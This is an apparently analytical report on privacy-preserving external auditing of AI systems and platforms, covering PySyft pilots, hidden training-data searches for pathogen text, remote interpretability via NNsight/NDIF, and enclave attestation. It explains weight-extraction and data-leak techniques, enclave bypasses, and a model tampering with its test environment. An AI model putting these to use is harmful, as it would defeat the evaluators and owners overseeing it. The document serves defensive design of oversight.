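OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* presents the difference between LinkedIn and Dailymotion as a finding, but it may partly reflect what each platform's data recorded. LinkedIn's data covered one top post per session, in feeds that depend heavily on each user's contacts, while Dailymotion's covered recommended videos. The gap between Dailymotion's two algorithms is easier to interpret because both serve the same site. LinkedIn's two rankers differ by little more than the margins of error.

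The most informative result is that Dailymotion's recommendation algorithms treat sensitive videos differently. The company gives each video a "suggestiveness" score based on signs of violence and sexual content. Algorithm A, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while algorithms B and C recommended only videos scoring below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues infer that the company separates the content deliberately, perhaps to protect advertisers' brands or comply with regulation. Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

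Outsiders could hardly have learned this from the website alone. But the researchers relied on Dailymotion's own score, so any video the company scored wrongly would have misled them too. The published accounts also contain no findings about terrorist content, the reason for the Christchurch Call. And no one can tell from records of a site's recommendations whether the site changed viewers' opinions.

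### Who did the pilot, and who described it

The four researchers, whom Wagh and colleagues (2025) call independent, were independent of the platforms but had close ties to OpenMined, which made the software. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia wrote the pilot's technical report, and all four appear under OpenMined's name on the paper by Wagh and colleagues. Buckley said in an interview with OpenMined (2024) that his first project within the organisation was acting as an "external researcher" in this pilot. While the pilot was still running, OpenMined (2023) described Bandy, then a doctoral student at Northwestern University, as a member of its core team.

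OpenMined acknowledged in its case study that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. The pilot therefore shows what people close to the developers could do with PySyft, and an ordinary academic might have had much more trouble using it.

Most of the evidence also comes from parties with a stake in the software. The case study on the British government's website is written in OpenMined's voice, and OpenMined thanks the Christchurch Call, Microsoft and Twitter for early funding and support. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but a report by researchers with no connection to the project, including the queries that failed, would be more useful than another demonstration.

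### Searching a hidden training set

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a later test that came closer to the needs of AI research. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open language models, hosted a non-public training dataset and let an outside evaluator query it through PySyft. The aim was to find out whether an evaluator could look for dangerous biological knowledge in the data without being able to read it.

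The dataset had more than 200,000 documents. They came from two text collections, Falcon-RefinedWeb and OpenOrca, and from a private set that Britain's AI Safety Institute supplied because it often mentioned the chosen organisms. These organisms were the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and RSV, which served as fairly harmless stand-ins for worse pathogens.

The evaluator searched with TF-IDF, a standard method that gives a document a high score for a term if the term occurs often in that document and in few others. The usual formula is f × log(N/n), where f is how often the term occurs in the document, N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the term.

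EleutherAI reports precision and recall for each search. Precision is the share of returned documents that were among the known dangerous ones, and recall is the share of the known dangerous documents that the search returned.

| Term searched for | Recall | Precision | Share of the dataset that the search returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *subtilis* | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |
| influenza | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
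| RSV | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |

The search for *subtilis* worked fairly well, probably because people rarely write the name any other way. For RSV, almost nine out of ten documents returned were false alarms, and the search still missed 40% of the relevant documents, many of which were about products and reagents. EleutherAI's staff looked through the roughly 60 flagged documents and gave the evaluator only a summary.

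These numbers are more useful as a warning about the method than as a finding about the data, since the organisers had planted the hazardous documents themselves. They could calculate precision and recall only because they knew which documents were hazardous. An evaluator searching a company's real training data would have no such list, and might report a count of 60 without knowing that most of the hits were false. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure how well a search performs before they send it. They could do this on public text in which they have planted known examples.

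Researchers may still be able to use a count that includes false alarms to answer a simple question, such as whether a pathogen appears in the data at all. The count cannot support a claim that the company has removed nearly all the dangerous material, because the search missed at least 40% of it for two of the three terms.

### The agreement with the American government

On 27 March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the partners will use PySyft and its successors to study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, models or test questions must stay confidential. They hope to inform voluntary standards and good practice, for example on measuring how much AI raises workers'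 productivity.

The announcement names no AI company, dataset or timetable, and no results appeared to have been published by early December 2026. OpenMined took part in a secure-enclave test of a Gemini model in August, but Google DeepMind (2026) does not list CAISI among the partners. The agreement is evidence of official interest, but nobody can judge the method by it yet.

### When the owner refuses or stalls

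The owner can turn down a request or leave it pending. OpenMined acknowledges that researchers have to wait for code reviews, which also take up the owner's staff time. When a request is delayed, the researcher often cannot tell whether the owner is busy or reluctant to approve it.

OpenMined's technical remedy is automatic approval. The owner sets rules in advance, and the server accepts any query that meets them. LinkedIn's limits worked roughly this way, with software enforcing a budget for each researcher. Automatic approval removes most of the waiting, but only for kinds of query the owner has already agreed to.

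For the rest, researchers need a contract or a law. A contract can set a deadline for each review, require written reasons for a refusal, and let an intermediary decide disputes. Publishing the number of refused and overdue requests would also help, because it would reveal when a company approves only harmless questions. Beers and Toner point to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require social media companies to provide internal data to projects vetted by the National Science Foundation. A similar duty to open AI training data would need a separate law.

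### When the owner loads the wrong data

A company that fears a result could delete unfavorable records before loading the data, or run the program correctly and then change the number it sends back. PySyft's ordinary workflow offers little protection against either, because the company controls both the data and the machine. EleutherAI's list of future improvements includes proof that an evaluation ran as specified on the promised data. Beers and Toner likewise leave checks against deleted logs and swapped models to future versions.

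As a partial remedy, the owner can publish a cryptographic hash of the dataset before it knows the questions. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. If an intermediary or an attested enclave later runs the analysis and finds the same hash, the owner has not edited the data since publishing it. If the owner runs the check itself, it can report the expected hash even if it has changed the data.

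A hash also cannot show that the data were complete in the first place. Researchers can test for missing records by planting their own. They might watch a few hundred videos on a platform from test accounts, keep a private list, and later ask for the count of those views in the log. A shortfall would suggest missing records. The test catches careless or wholesale deletion, but a company that removes only records on one sensitive topic could pass it. An inspector with legal power to compare the loaded data with the company's working systems would catch more omissions.

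### When the code hides a leak

The owner also has reason to worry that a program's results will leak private data. In a program meant to count documents, a few lines of code could convert a page of private text into one very large number and add it to the count, because whole numbers in Python have no maximum size. A reviewer would notice a result with 5,000 digits, but an attacker could leak a few characters at a time through many plausible totals.

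The data owner's first defence is to read the code, which works best when the program is short. Owners can make this easier by requiring simple code, allowing only well-known libraries and fixing the form of the result beforehand, such as two whole numbers below a million. The machine that runs the job should have no network connection. Syft-client runs jobs in isolated Python environments, but an ordinary Python virtual environment only separates software packages and does not block internet access.

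Other software, such as the remote analysis tool BastionLab, limits what researchers can write. BastionLab's *Remote data science* argues that running arbitrary code causes serious security problems, and the tool's developers try to restrict it as far as possible. This makes review easier but rules out some research. A limited set of operations is probably enough for counts and averages, but a new kind of analysis may need the full language and a slow human review. If researchers must also keep their method secret from the owner, a neutral party has to do the review, or it has to run inside an enclave.

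### When mock data mislead

According to Wagh and colleagues, the researchers in the LinkedIn study could not have run successful queries without mock data, but it differed from the real data in important ways. The mock dataset was smaller, and its values followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real values had long tails and many outliers. Code that had worked on the mock data ran into unexpected problems on the real data, and the researchers had to send further requests to learn what the real data looked like.

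The difference can make a result misleading even when the code runs without an error. An average describes a typical value well in bell-shaped data. But if a few posts get millions of views and most get ten, the average describes almost none of them, and the researcher should have asked for the median.

The easiest remedy is to make the mock data as messy as the real data. The owner can copy the real proportion of missing values, the range of text lengths and the approximate spread of each column, then add duplicates and broken records. Wagh and colleagues also allow a mock dataset to include a few real records or an old snapshot. Including them would make the mock data more realistic but would reveal those records to the researcher, so this option suits public posts better than private conversations.

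Researchers can also use their first request to ask for a description of the data, as the Christchurch Call team did. Percentiles and counts of missing values and duplicates will show most of the problems that would ruin a later query. If the owner limits the total number of queries or the information they may reveal, the researchers should set aside part of that allowance for mistakes.

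## Experimenting on the internals of a model hosted by someone else

Reading every program before it runs, as Dailymotion's staff did, is too slow for researchers exploring a model's activations. NNsight, a free Python library from Northeastern University, lets them read and change activations without waiting for approval. The model runs on machines that belong to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation funds. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is open to academic users with an American affiliation or collaborator.

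The developers were trying to solve a problem of cost rather than secrecy. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) looked at 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%. Better open models existed, but many academics lacked the hardware or engineering skill to run them.

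### How a remote experiment works

The researcher's computer first downloads an outline of the model, with the names and shapes of its layers but none of its weights. The researcher writes ordinary-looking code that reads or changes activations. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight records each operation in an intervention graph, a list of steps and the connections between them, instead of running the code immediately. It can check right away whether the shapes of the arrays are compatible. It sends the graph to the server, which already has the model in memory. The server runs the model and carries out the researcher's steps at the right points, which the developers call interleaving. It sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

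Two kinds of connection link the researcher's code to the model's calculation. A getter copies a value from the model's calculation into the researcher's code. A setter replaces a value in the model's calculation with one from the researcher's code, and the model continues with the new value. In the paper's notation, the model has values V and operations A, the researcher's code has values V′ and operations A′, a getter is a pair in V × A′, and a setter is a pair in V′ × A. The connections may not form a loop. For example, a researcher can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 10 finishes before layer 20 produces a value.

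The paper's example changes three numbers inside Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The version below uses the library's current commands and saves less.

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
step = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    step.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
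    word = model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(word))
```

Python counts from zero, so `layers[16]` is the seventeenth layer. Each layer contains a block that processes every token separately, and `down_proj` is the last step of that block. A getter fetches the 14,336 numbers that enter this step for the last token of the prompt. The code sets three of them (neurons 394, 5490 and 8929) to 10, and a setter puts the changed list back, which alters what the later layers receive. A second getter reads the logits at the end, and the code picks the token with the highest one. With this change, the model continues the sentence with "lie" instead of "truth".

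The example shows how to use the software, but it is poor evidence about how the model represents truth because it has only one prompt and no comparison. To claim that these neurons reverse the model's meaning, a researcher would have to try many sentences and check whether setting three randomly chosen neurons to 10 has the same effect.

The amount of data downloaded depends on what the researcher saves. The original example downloads the model's whole output, which has a score for each of more than 128,000 vocabulary tokens at every position in the prompt, and finds the highest score on the researcher's computer. The version above finds the highest score on the server and downloads one number.

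The library no longer works quite as the paper describes. NDIF's *nnsight*, the download page for version 0.6.2, explains that the library captures the researcher's code and runs it directly in a separate thread, which waits until the model reaches the relevant layer. By late November 2026 the library had reached version 0.8.4, and NDIF was inviting users to write ordinary Python against any internal value. This is easier for researchers, but a secretive owner would probably prefer the older design, because a program can check each operation in a recorded list before anything runs, while nobody can reliably tell what arbitrary Python code will do.

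### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a powerful machine reserved for one researcher, the usual arrangement at a computing centre. They timed loading the model and running one round of activation patching on 32 examples. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, one run might use the prompt "The Louvre is located in the city of" and the other the same sentence about the Colosseum. Copying an early layer's activation for "Colosseum" into the Louvre run changes the answer from Paris to Rome. This suggests that the copied activation carries the information the model uses to identify the building.

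| Model | Where it ran | Loading | One round of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reserved machine | 6.0 s | 0.33 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NDIF | 0.5 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Reserved machine | 43.6 s | 1.99 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | NDIF | 0.7 s | 2.37 s |

NDIF saves time only because the model is already loaded. Each round of patching is slower than on a reserved machine, because the request and the result have to cross a network. A researcher on a reserved machine would make up for the slow loading after about 114 rounds with the 70-billion-parameter model, and after about eight with the smaller model. The better argument for sharing is that the researcher doesn't have to pay for several expensive processors that sit idle between experiments. However, researchers who share a server may have to wait for each other. In a test with 1 to 100 simulated users, the typical waiting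 time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server ran their requests one at a time.

The other comparison was with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host a few layers of a large model. The two were about equally fast when the researchers only ran the model, but NDIF was much faster at patching. Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer to be changed and then get them back, while NDIF changes them on the machines running the model. Petals would also suit a closed model badly, because every experiment sends raw activations to an outsider.

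### The European pilot

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis et al., 2025) tested whether a small European university could run such a service. From 12 May to 25 June 2025, Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany offered NNsight on a server with eight graphics processors. Twenty-nine researchers applied, and the organisers accepted 16, from seven countries, partly based on whether the hardware could handle their plans.

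The largest of the main models had 70 billion parameters and occupied five of the eight processors. Participants used this model only occasionally and mostly worked on an 8-billion-parameter model and on GPT-2, whose small version has 124 million parameters and runs on an ordinary laptop. The pilot is therefore better evidence of whether people like the software than of whether they need somebody else's hardware.

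Participants liked the system, rating the introduction and ease of use 4.2 out of 5 on average and its intuitiveness 4.0. But few of them gave feedback, as Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge. About half of those who answered thought they had saved 10–30% of their time, another 33% thought they had saved 30–50%, and one person thought they had saved more. Those shares are consistent with six respondents.

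Requests peaked at more than 700 in one day near the end, and the server handled most of them. Models sometimes froze, and some crashed when spread over several processors. Participants also complained about downloading activations, which took up to 30 minutes. Researchers evidently save activations in bulk when they can, which an owner protecting secrets could not allow.

### Why these services don't need to keep the weights secret

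NDIF and eDIF both host open-weight models. NDIF's *Get Started* describes a free service for large open-weight language models, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* gives Llama-3.1-405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B as examples. These services don't need to stop users from saving the weights, because users could download them anyway. The project's web page, also called *NNsight and NDIF*, lists access to model parameters as a feature.

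The paper describes some protections, but they don't hide the parameters from users. Users work with a copy of the parameters and can't change the originals, which keeps one user from spoiling the model for the next, but the copy contains the same numbers. Users also need the model provider's permission, which NDIF checks by having them fetch the model's outline from Hugging Face under the provider's rules. NDIF also restricts which Python modules remote code may use. This helps protect the server, but researchers can hardly do without PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, which can read weights as easily as activations.

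Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name the lack of closed models as a key limitation of NDIF. They describe ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as giving customers only black-box access. They say companies could technically support NDIF while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so. NDIF has not been tested this way on a model whose weights were secret.

### What a closed model would need

The server would have to accept only operations on a fixed list, such as averaging activations, comparing them, or adding a given amount to them. NNsight supports all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations, and the owner would have to check what each might leak, alone and in combination. The server would also have to block writing to files, opening network connections and printing messages. Alternatively, the owner could run no outside code next to the weights and offer only a few ready-made functions,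 as Tinker, a commercial service for training models, does. This is safer, but it limits researchers to what the owner thought to offer.

Parameters would have to be off limits, and removing the command that reads them would not be enough. The step in the truth-and-lie example multiplies its input x by a table of weights W to give an output y = Wx. If a researcher sets one number in x to 1 and the rest to 0, the output is exactly one column of W. Repeating this for all 14,336 positions yields the whole table, about 59 million weights. Because the step treats each token separately, a single run on a prompt of 14,336 tokens would be enough. Access to gradients would also expose W, since the gradient of one output number with respect to x is a row of W.

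So the owner has to control which getters and setters a researcher may combine, to prevent anyone from writing an arbitrary input to a step and reading its exact output. One option is to let researchers insert only activations that the model produced on some prompt, which is all that patching needs, and to return only the final answer or a score. This blocks that direct attack, but a patient user might still infer something from many permitted runs. Even unmodified activations reveal something about the model and the prompt, so the results need their own checks.

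Researchers often train probes, small models that predict some fact from the activations, and this raises the same difficulty. One of the paper's code samples trains a probe on the server to predict the second layer's output from the first layer's, then reports the probe's weights. This is harmless on an open model, but on a closed one it would give the researcher a rough imitation of the second layer. The owner could allow probes that give a yes-or-no answer and send the researcher only their accuracy.

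The server would have to hide layer names too. NNsight gives every user the model's outline, which would reveal a closed model's architecture. The server could offer labels such as "site B, about halfway through" and translate them internally. But the length of a saved list of activations reveals the layer's width, as does an error message about mismatched shapes. Hiding these would make debugging difficult. The owner could help by putting a small open model behind the same labels and letting researchers test their code on it, as they would on a mock asset.

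Limits on saved values are the one safeguard that NDIF's founders planned from early on. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes contracts that forbid extracting weights and a cap on how much data can leave the server. The cap should be so low that stealing a very large model would use up all users' combined allowance for months or years, which a watchful host would notice. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. If all users could download a combined 5 gigabytes a day, copying the model would take 400 days, or 100 days if the thief first compressed each weight to half a byte.

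Such a cap would also hurt honest researchers. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers per token, so saving every layer's output takes about 1.3 megabytes per token. Five gigabytes would cover about 3,800 tokens, the length of a long magazine article. The activations for one ordinary novel would take up as much space as the model's weights. Bau argues that researchers can do the full range of legitimate work with very small downloads, because NNsight lets them process activations on the server. That is plausible for a planned test, but less convincing for people who want to look through a lot of activations for something unexpected, as eDIF's participants may have been doing during those half-hour downloads. A cap also would not protect small secrets, such as the layout of the model.

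Finally, the host would have to isolate users from each other, especially if one of them has secret test questions. NDIF runs requests one at a time on a shared model and drops each user's changes afterwards. Its developers planned to combine several users' prompts in one run and give each user only their own slice of the activations. A mistake in the slicing would expose one evaluator's questions to another. Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool for remote experiments, runs arbitrary code, so it gives each user a separate copy of the model. Separate copies are the cautious choice for outsiders too, but they are expensive when a single copy fills a rack of processors.

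These rules would still allow useful research. For example, a researcher could repeat Casper and colleagues' test of whether a model's activations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. The researcher would send a few thousand labelled prompts, and the server would train a probe at site B and return its accuracy on prompts not used in training. The researcher could then ask the server to shift the activations in the direction the probe had found and report how often the model's answers changed. The researcher would receive only a few numbers, which would reveal no weights, layer names or raw activations.

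None of these rules protects the researcher from a dishonest host. Bau suggests using hosts that don't compete with either side, starting with the National Science Foundation's service, but a company would then have to trust that host with its weights.

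## Setting up a secure enclave and checking it from outside

A company could use an outside host without letting the host read the model's weights if the model ran in a secure enclave. The company and the evaluator would first have to check the enclave, which requires knowing how it starts.

### What happens when an enclave starts

Trask and colleagues explain in their paper on Google's double-blind pilot that the protection begins in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer also publishes certificates confirming that each public key belongs to a genuine chip.

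When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. No software can read this key, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. An operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

The enclave's software loads in layers, starting with the firmware (the low-level code that starts a machine) and ending with the application. Before each layer hands over control, it calculates a hash of the next one. In a common scheme, the chip keeps a running value m and updates it for each new layer L:

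m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(L))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software can add to m but can't reset it, so a malicious layer can't erase the evidence that it loaded. Engineers call the resulting values measurements. The trusted computing base is everything, from the chip to the application, that has to behave correctly for the protection to hold.

The chip then puts the measurements in a report and signs it. According to *PAL*M* (2026), the processor in Intel's TDX system first produces a report that covers the enclave's starting image and Intel's own management module. A separate "quoting enclave" then signs the report with a key that Intel has certified (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, *ENCLAVEX*, 2026).

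A dishonest operator could save a good report, start different software, and show the old report to the next visitor. The visitor can prevent this by sending a fresh random number (a nonce) and accepting only a report that contains it.

The operator could also forward the nonce to a genuine enclave, return its fresh report, and collect the visitor's data on an ordinary machine. To stop this, the enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys when it starts and includes the public one in its report. The visitor uses that key to set up the connection, so only the enclave that produced the report can read the data. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) treats this as a separate requirement because attestation alone describes an environment, not the endpoint that receives the data.

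### What to check before sending anything

The company and the evaluator each go through the same procedure, and neither has to rely on the other's verdict.

1. Get the source code of the enclave's software and review it, or choose someone to review it.
2. Build the software from that source and calculate the measurements it should produce.
3. Send the enclave a nonce and receive its report.
4. Check the signature, follow the certificates up to the manufacturer's own, and make sure the manufacturer has not revoked any of them.
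5. Check that the report contains the nonce and that debugging is off.
6. Reject the machine if its firmware is older than a version you chose in advance.
7. Compare every measurement with the expected value.
8. Only then send the weights or questions, encrypted for the key in the report.

The minimum firmware version matters because a chip with a known security flaw still produces valid signatures. According to Trask and colleagues, the chip ties its firmware's security version to the key that signs the report, so a machine with old firmware can't produce a valid report for a newer version. Whoever sets the minimum has to raise it as researchers find new flaws.

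### Why a valid signature proves little

A valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software. It doesn't show that this software keeps secrets.

Suppose the enclave runs an SSH server, a standard program for logging in to a computer remotely, and has no firewall. The chip measures the SSH server along with everything else and signs an accurate report. After the evaluator sends its questions, an administrator logs in and reads them or changes the code. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the administrator is working inside the enclave. The evaluator could have prevented it only by noticing the SSH server in the source code and refusing to continue.

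Schambach and colleagues found a similar weakness in ordinary cloud practice. Many companies manage their software with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across many machines. A Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to enter an enclave that has passed attestation and act there with full privileges. The researchers address this by measuring the AI application separately, giving the decryption keys only to that application, and disabling the functions that copy a running program's memory. This makes the administrator's access much less useful, but it adds another component to review.

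The chip measures software as it loads, so its measurements don't change if a model alters a program that is already running, just as they don't change when an administrator logs in. This casts doubt on Trask and colleagues' speculation that an enclave could help in testing very capable models. They expect that if a model tampered with its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt at once. To get that automatic halt, the designers would have to add software that keeps measuring the environment and that the model can't tamper with.

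Secure software can still run a badly designed test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for AI systems that help score grant applications. An auditor can verify which model and scoring rules the agency used, but not whether the scores were fair. Likewise, an attested safety test with badly chosen questions gives a genuine score that is a poor measure of safety.

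### Reproducible builds and public logs

People review source code, but the chip measures a hash of the program built from it. Two builds of the same source often differ, for example because each contains its build time. A reviewer who gets a different hash then can't tell whether the cause is a harmless date or a hidden function that copies data.

A reproducible build removes this uncertainty, because everyone who builds the same source gets exactly the same file. An evaluator doesn't have to rebuild it personally. Trask and colleagues point out that all honest rebuilders get the same result, so one published mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

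Reproducibility is hard to achieve. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three usual stages of a build: compiling the program, packing it with the files it needs, and turning the package into an enclave image. All three have to be reproducible. If they are not, reviewers can use software that compares the finished program with the source code, or rely on a ready-made program that outsiders have already checked. The paper also warns about the build tools, citing a 2016 security talk that showed developers were downloading enclave-building tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. In Google's 2026 pilot, outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system.

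A company could also publish clean software for reviewers and run a different version for one evaluator. It can't hide that this version exists if the evaluator accepts only software whose measurements appear in a public log that nobody can secretly edit.

Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a customer's device sends data only to servers whose attested software is in the log. Apple promises to publish the finished programs within 90 days of logging them, or sooner if an update is available, so customers may be using software that no outsider has inspected. This may be acceptable for phone users, since Apple knows that researchers will eventually see the program. An evaluator with irreplaceable test questions should wait to send them until outsiders have finished reviewing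 the software.

### Choosing a processor enclave

Enclaves differ in how much software they enclose. Intel's older SGX technology protects selected parts of a single program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) notes that protecting a whole virtual machine makes it easier to move existing software into an enclave but enlarges the trusted computing base. The reviewer then has to consider an entire operating system rather than a small program.

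| Technology | What it isolates | Whose keys vouch for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected parts of a program | Intel's |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Intel's |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | AMD's |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine with one channel to its host | Amazon's |
| NVIDIA H100 and Blackwell | A GPU attached to a protected virtual machine | NVIDIA's, plus Intel's or AMD's |

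Amazon designs the Nitro hardware and also runs the cloud, so users have to trust one company for both. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the cloud provider and the chip maker are usually separate companies, and an attacker would need the help of both. Amazon says its staff have no way into customers' machines, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite an outside review of this claim by the security firm NCC Group. The review is useful evidence, but an evaluator who is suspicious of Amazon gains less from Nitro than from a chip made by another company.

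### Adding the GPU

Large models run mainly on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. A CPU enclave doesn't automatically cover a GPU, because data must leave the enclave's protected memory to reach it. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists support for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

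*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that this mode also requires a host processor with TDX or AMD's equivalent. NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware first agree on a secret key. Attestation follows, and the GPU accepts programs only if attestation succeeds. The two processors then exchange encrypted data through a "bounce buffer", a shared area of ordinary memory where the operator can see the data but not decrypt it. With suitable hardware, a newer method encrypts the link directly, so the buffer isn't needed.

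Sources disagree about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. *C8s* (2026) describes it as encrypted. But Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the H100, write that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them. On their account, the weights there are protected because the GPU blocks outside access and because memory sealed in the same package as the processor is difficult to probe.

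Confidential mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters, which developers normally use to see how well a program runs, because the counts could reveal information about the data. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on, and an evaluator should refuse a GPU in that mode.

### Joining the two reports

The GPU produces its own attestation report. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, receives the signed report and follows the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's. According to Schambach and colleagues, the software then queries NVIDIA's online services to check whether any certificate has been revoked and to get the correct measurements for that driver and firmware.

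Valid processor and GPU reports are not enough unless something connects them. An operator could present a processor report from one machine and a GPU report from another, then run the model on an unprotected GPU. The virtual machine can prevent this because it shares a key with its GPU, but only if its software always checks the GPU. An outsider can use the measurements in the processor's report to confirm that the virtual machine runs software that performs this check.

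Designers can also join the reports directly. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU's evidence into a field of the TDX report that software can fill in. The field holds only 64 bytes, so a practical version would store a hash there, such as

d = H(nonce ‖ channel key ‖ GPU report)

The enclave sends the full GPU report separately. The evaluator recalculates d and compares it with the value the processor signed. A match ties the GPU report to this enclave, connection and check.

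Outside services can do part of the work. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and NVIDIA, describe a service that checks both processors and issues either one combined certificate of approval or two separate ones. The combined certificate is simpler for the evaluator, who would otherwise have to make sure that the two certificates belong to the same machine.

### Protecting several GPUs together

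The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so their weights have to be spread over several, which constantly exchange intermediate results. On Hopper machines, NVIDIA's setup assigns all eight GPUs to one protected virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic among the GPUs over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. The attestation also covers the four switches that connect the GPUs, so the evaluator can at least check the switches' configuration. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the NVLink traffic too.

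The eight-GPU limit matters for the biggest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives 183 gigabytes of usable memory for each B200, a Blackwell GPU, so eight of them have 1,464 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights fits, with some room left for the calculation, if each weight takes one byte, but not if each takes two. Trask and colleagues name evaluations across many machines as their next goal. Each machine would then have to attest to the others before they exchanged any part of the model.

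### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

The paper by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic sets out principles for a system that hides customers' prompts, the model's weights, or both. It doesn't report on a running service. An evaluator with secret questions would take the customer's place.

The company encrypts its weights and can then keep them in ordinary cloud storage. A general-purpose program called a loader starts inside the enclave and copies in the encrypted file. The loader needs a decryption key from a separate key server to open the file, so it sends the server an attestation report that includes a fresh public key. The server checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends the encrypted key back. The evaluator can check the same enclave and encrypt the questions so that only the loader can read them.

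The loader contains no secrets, so the company can let everyone inspect its code. The weights and the architecture arrive later, as encrypted data. The same loader can run many models, so reviewers don't have to start again for each one. But if a secret description of the architecture can make the loader do almost anything, the loader's hash reveals little about what will happen to the questions. The loader therefore has to restrict that description to calculations and keep it from accessing the network.

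The key server needs as much protection as the enclave. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who took over the company's administrator account could change the service's rules and get the weights without attacking the enclave. The company could instead run its own server, which takes careful engineering, or keep the key inside an enclave from the start. According to the paper, a RAND report on protecting weights in effect requires keeping the key in an enclave at its two highest security levels.

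Old software is another danger. Suppose the company fixes a serious bug in the loader but forgets to remove the old version's measurements from the key server's list. An attacker can start the old loader, pass attestation, and use the bug to steal the weights.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's service for ordinary customers addresses a problem evaluators also face, which is how to send private text to a company's model without letting the company's staff read it. Apple left remote login and general-purpose logging out of the servers' software, and staff receive only a fixed set of technical measurements. An outside company relays the requests to hide the sender's internet address, which makes it harder to direct one person's requests to a compromised server.

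These servers originally used only Apple's own chips. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that attestation gives customers limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the keys behind it. An evaluator would face the same problem with any AI company that made its own chips, because the company being tested would be vouching for its own hardware.

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run the service in Google's data centres, on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the evidence for components that could leak customers' data now rests on at least two independent manufacturers. This partly answers the objection, although Apple still decides which software its devices will accept. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the hardware, which outsiders can check cryptographically. Most designs leave the host's operating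 system out of the trusted computing base because it can't read the enclave's memory, but Apple includes it because a hostile host might still learn secrets indirectly.

Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. Ernst & Young audited Apple's controls over setting up these servers (Apple's *SOC 3*, 2026), but the audit period ended on 30 April, before the announcement.

### Who still has to be trusted

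Every design still requires trusting the chip maker. If it signed a certificate for a fake chip, or lost control of its signing keys, an attacker could produce convincing reports for an enclave that didn't exist.

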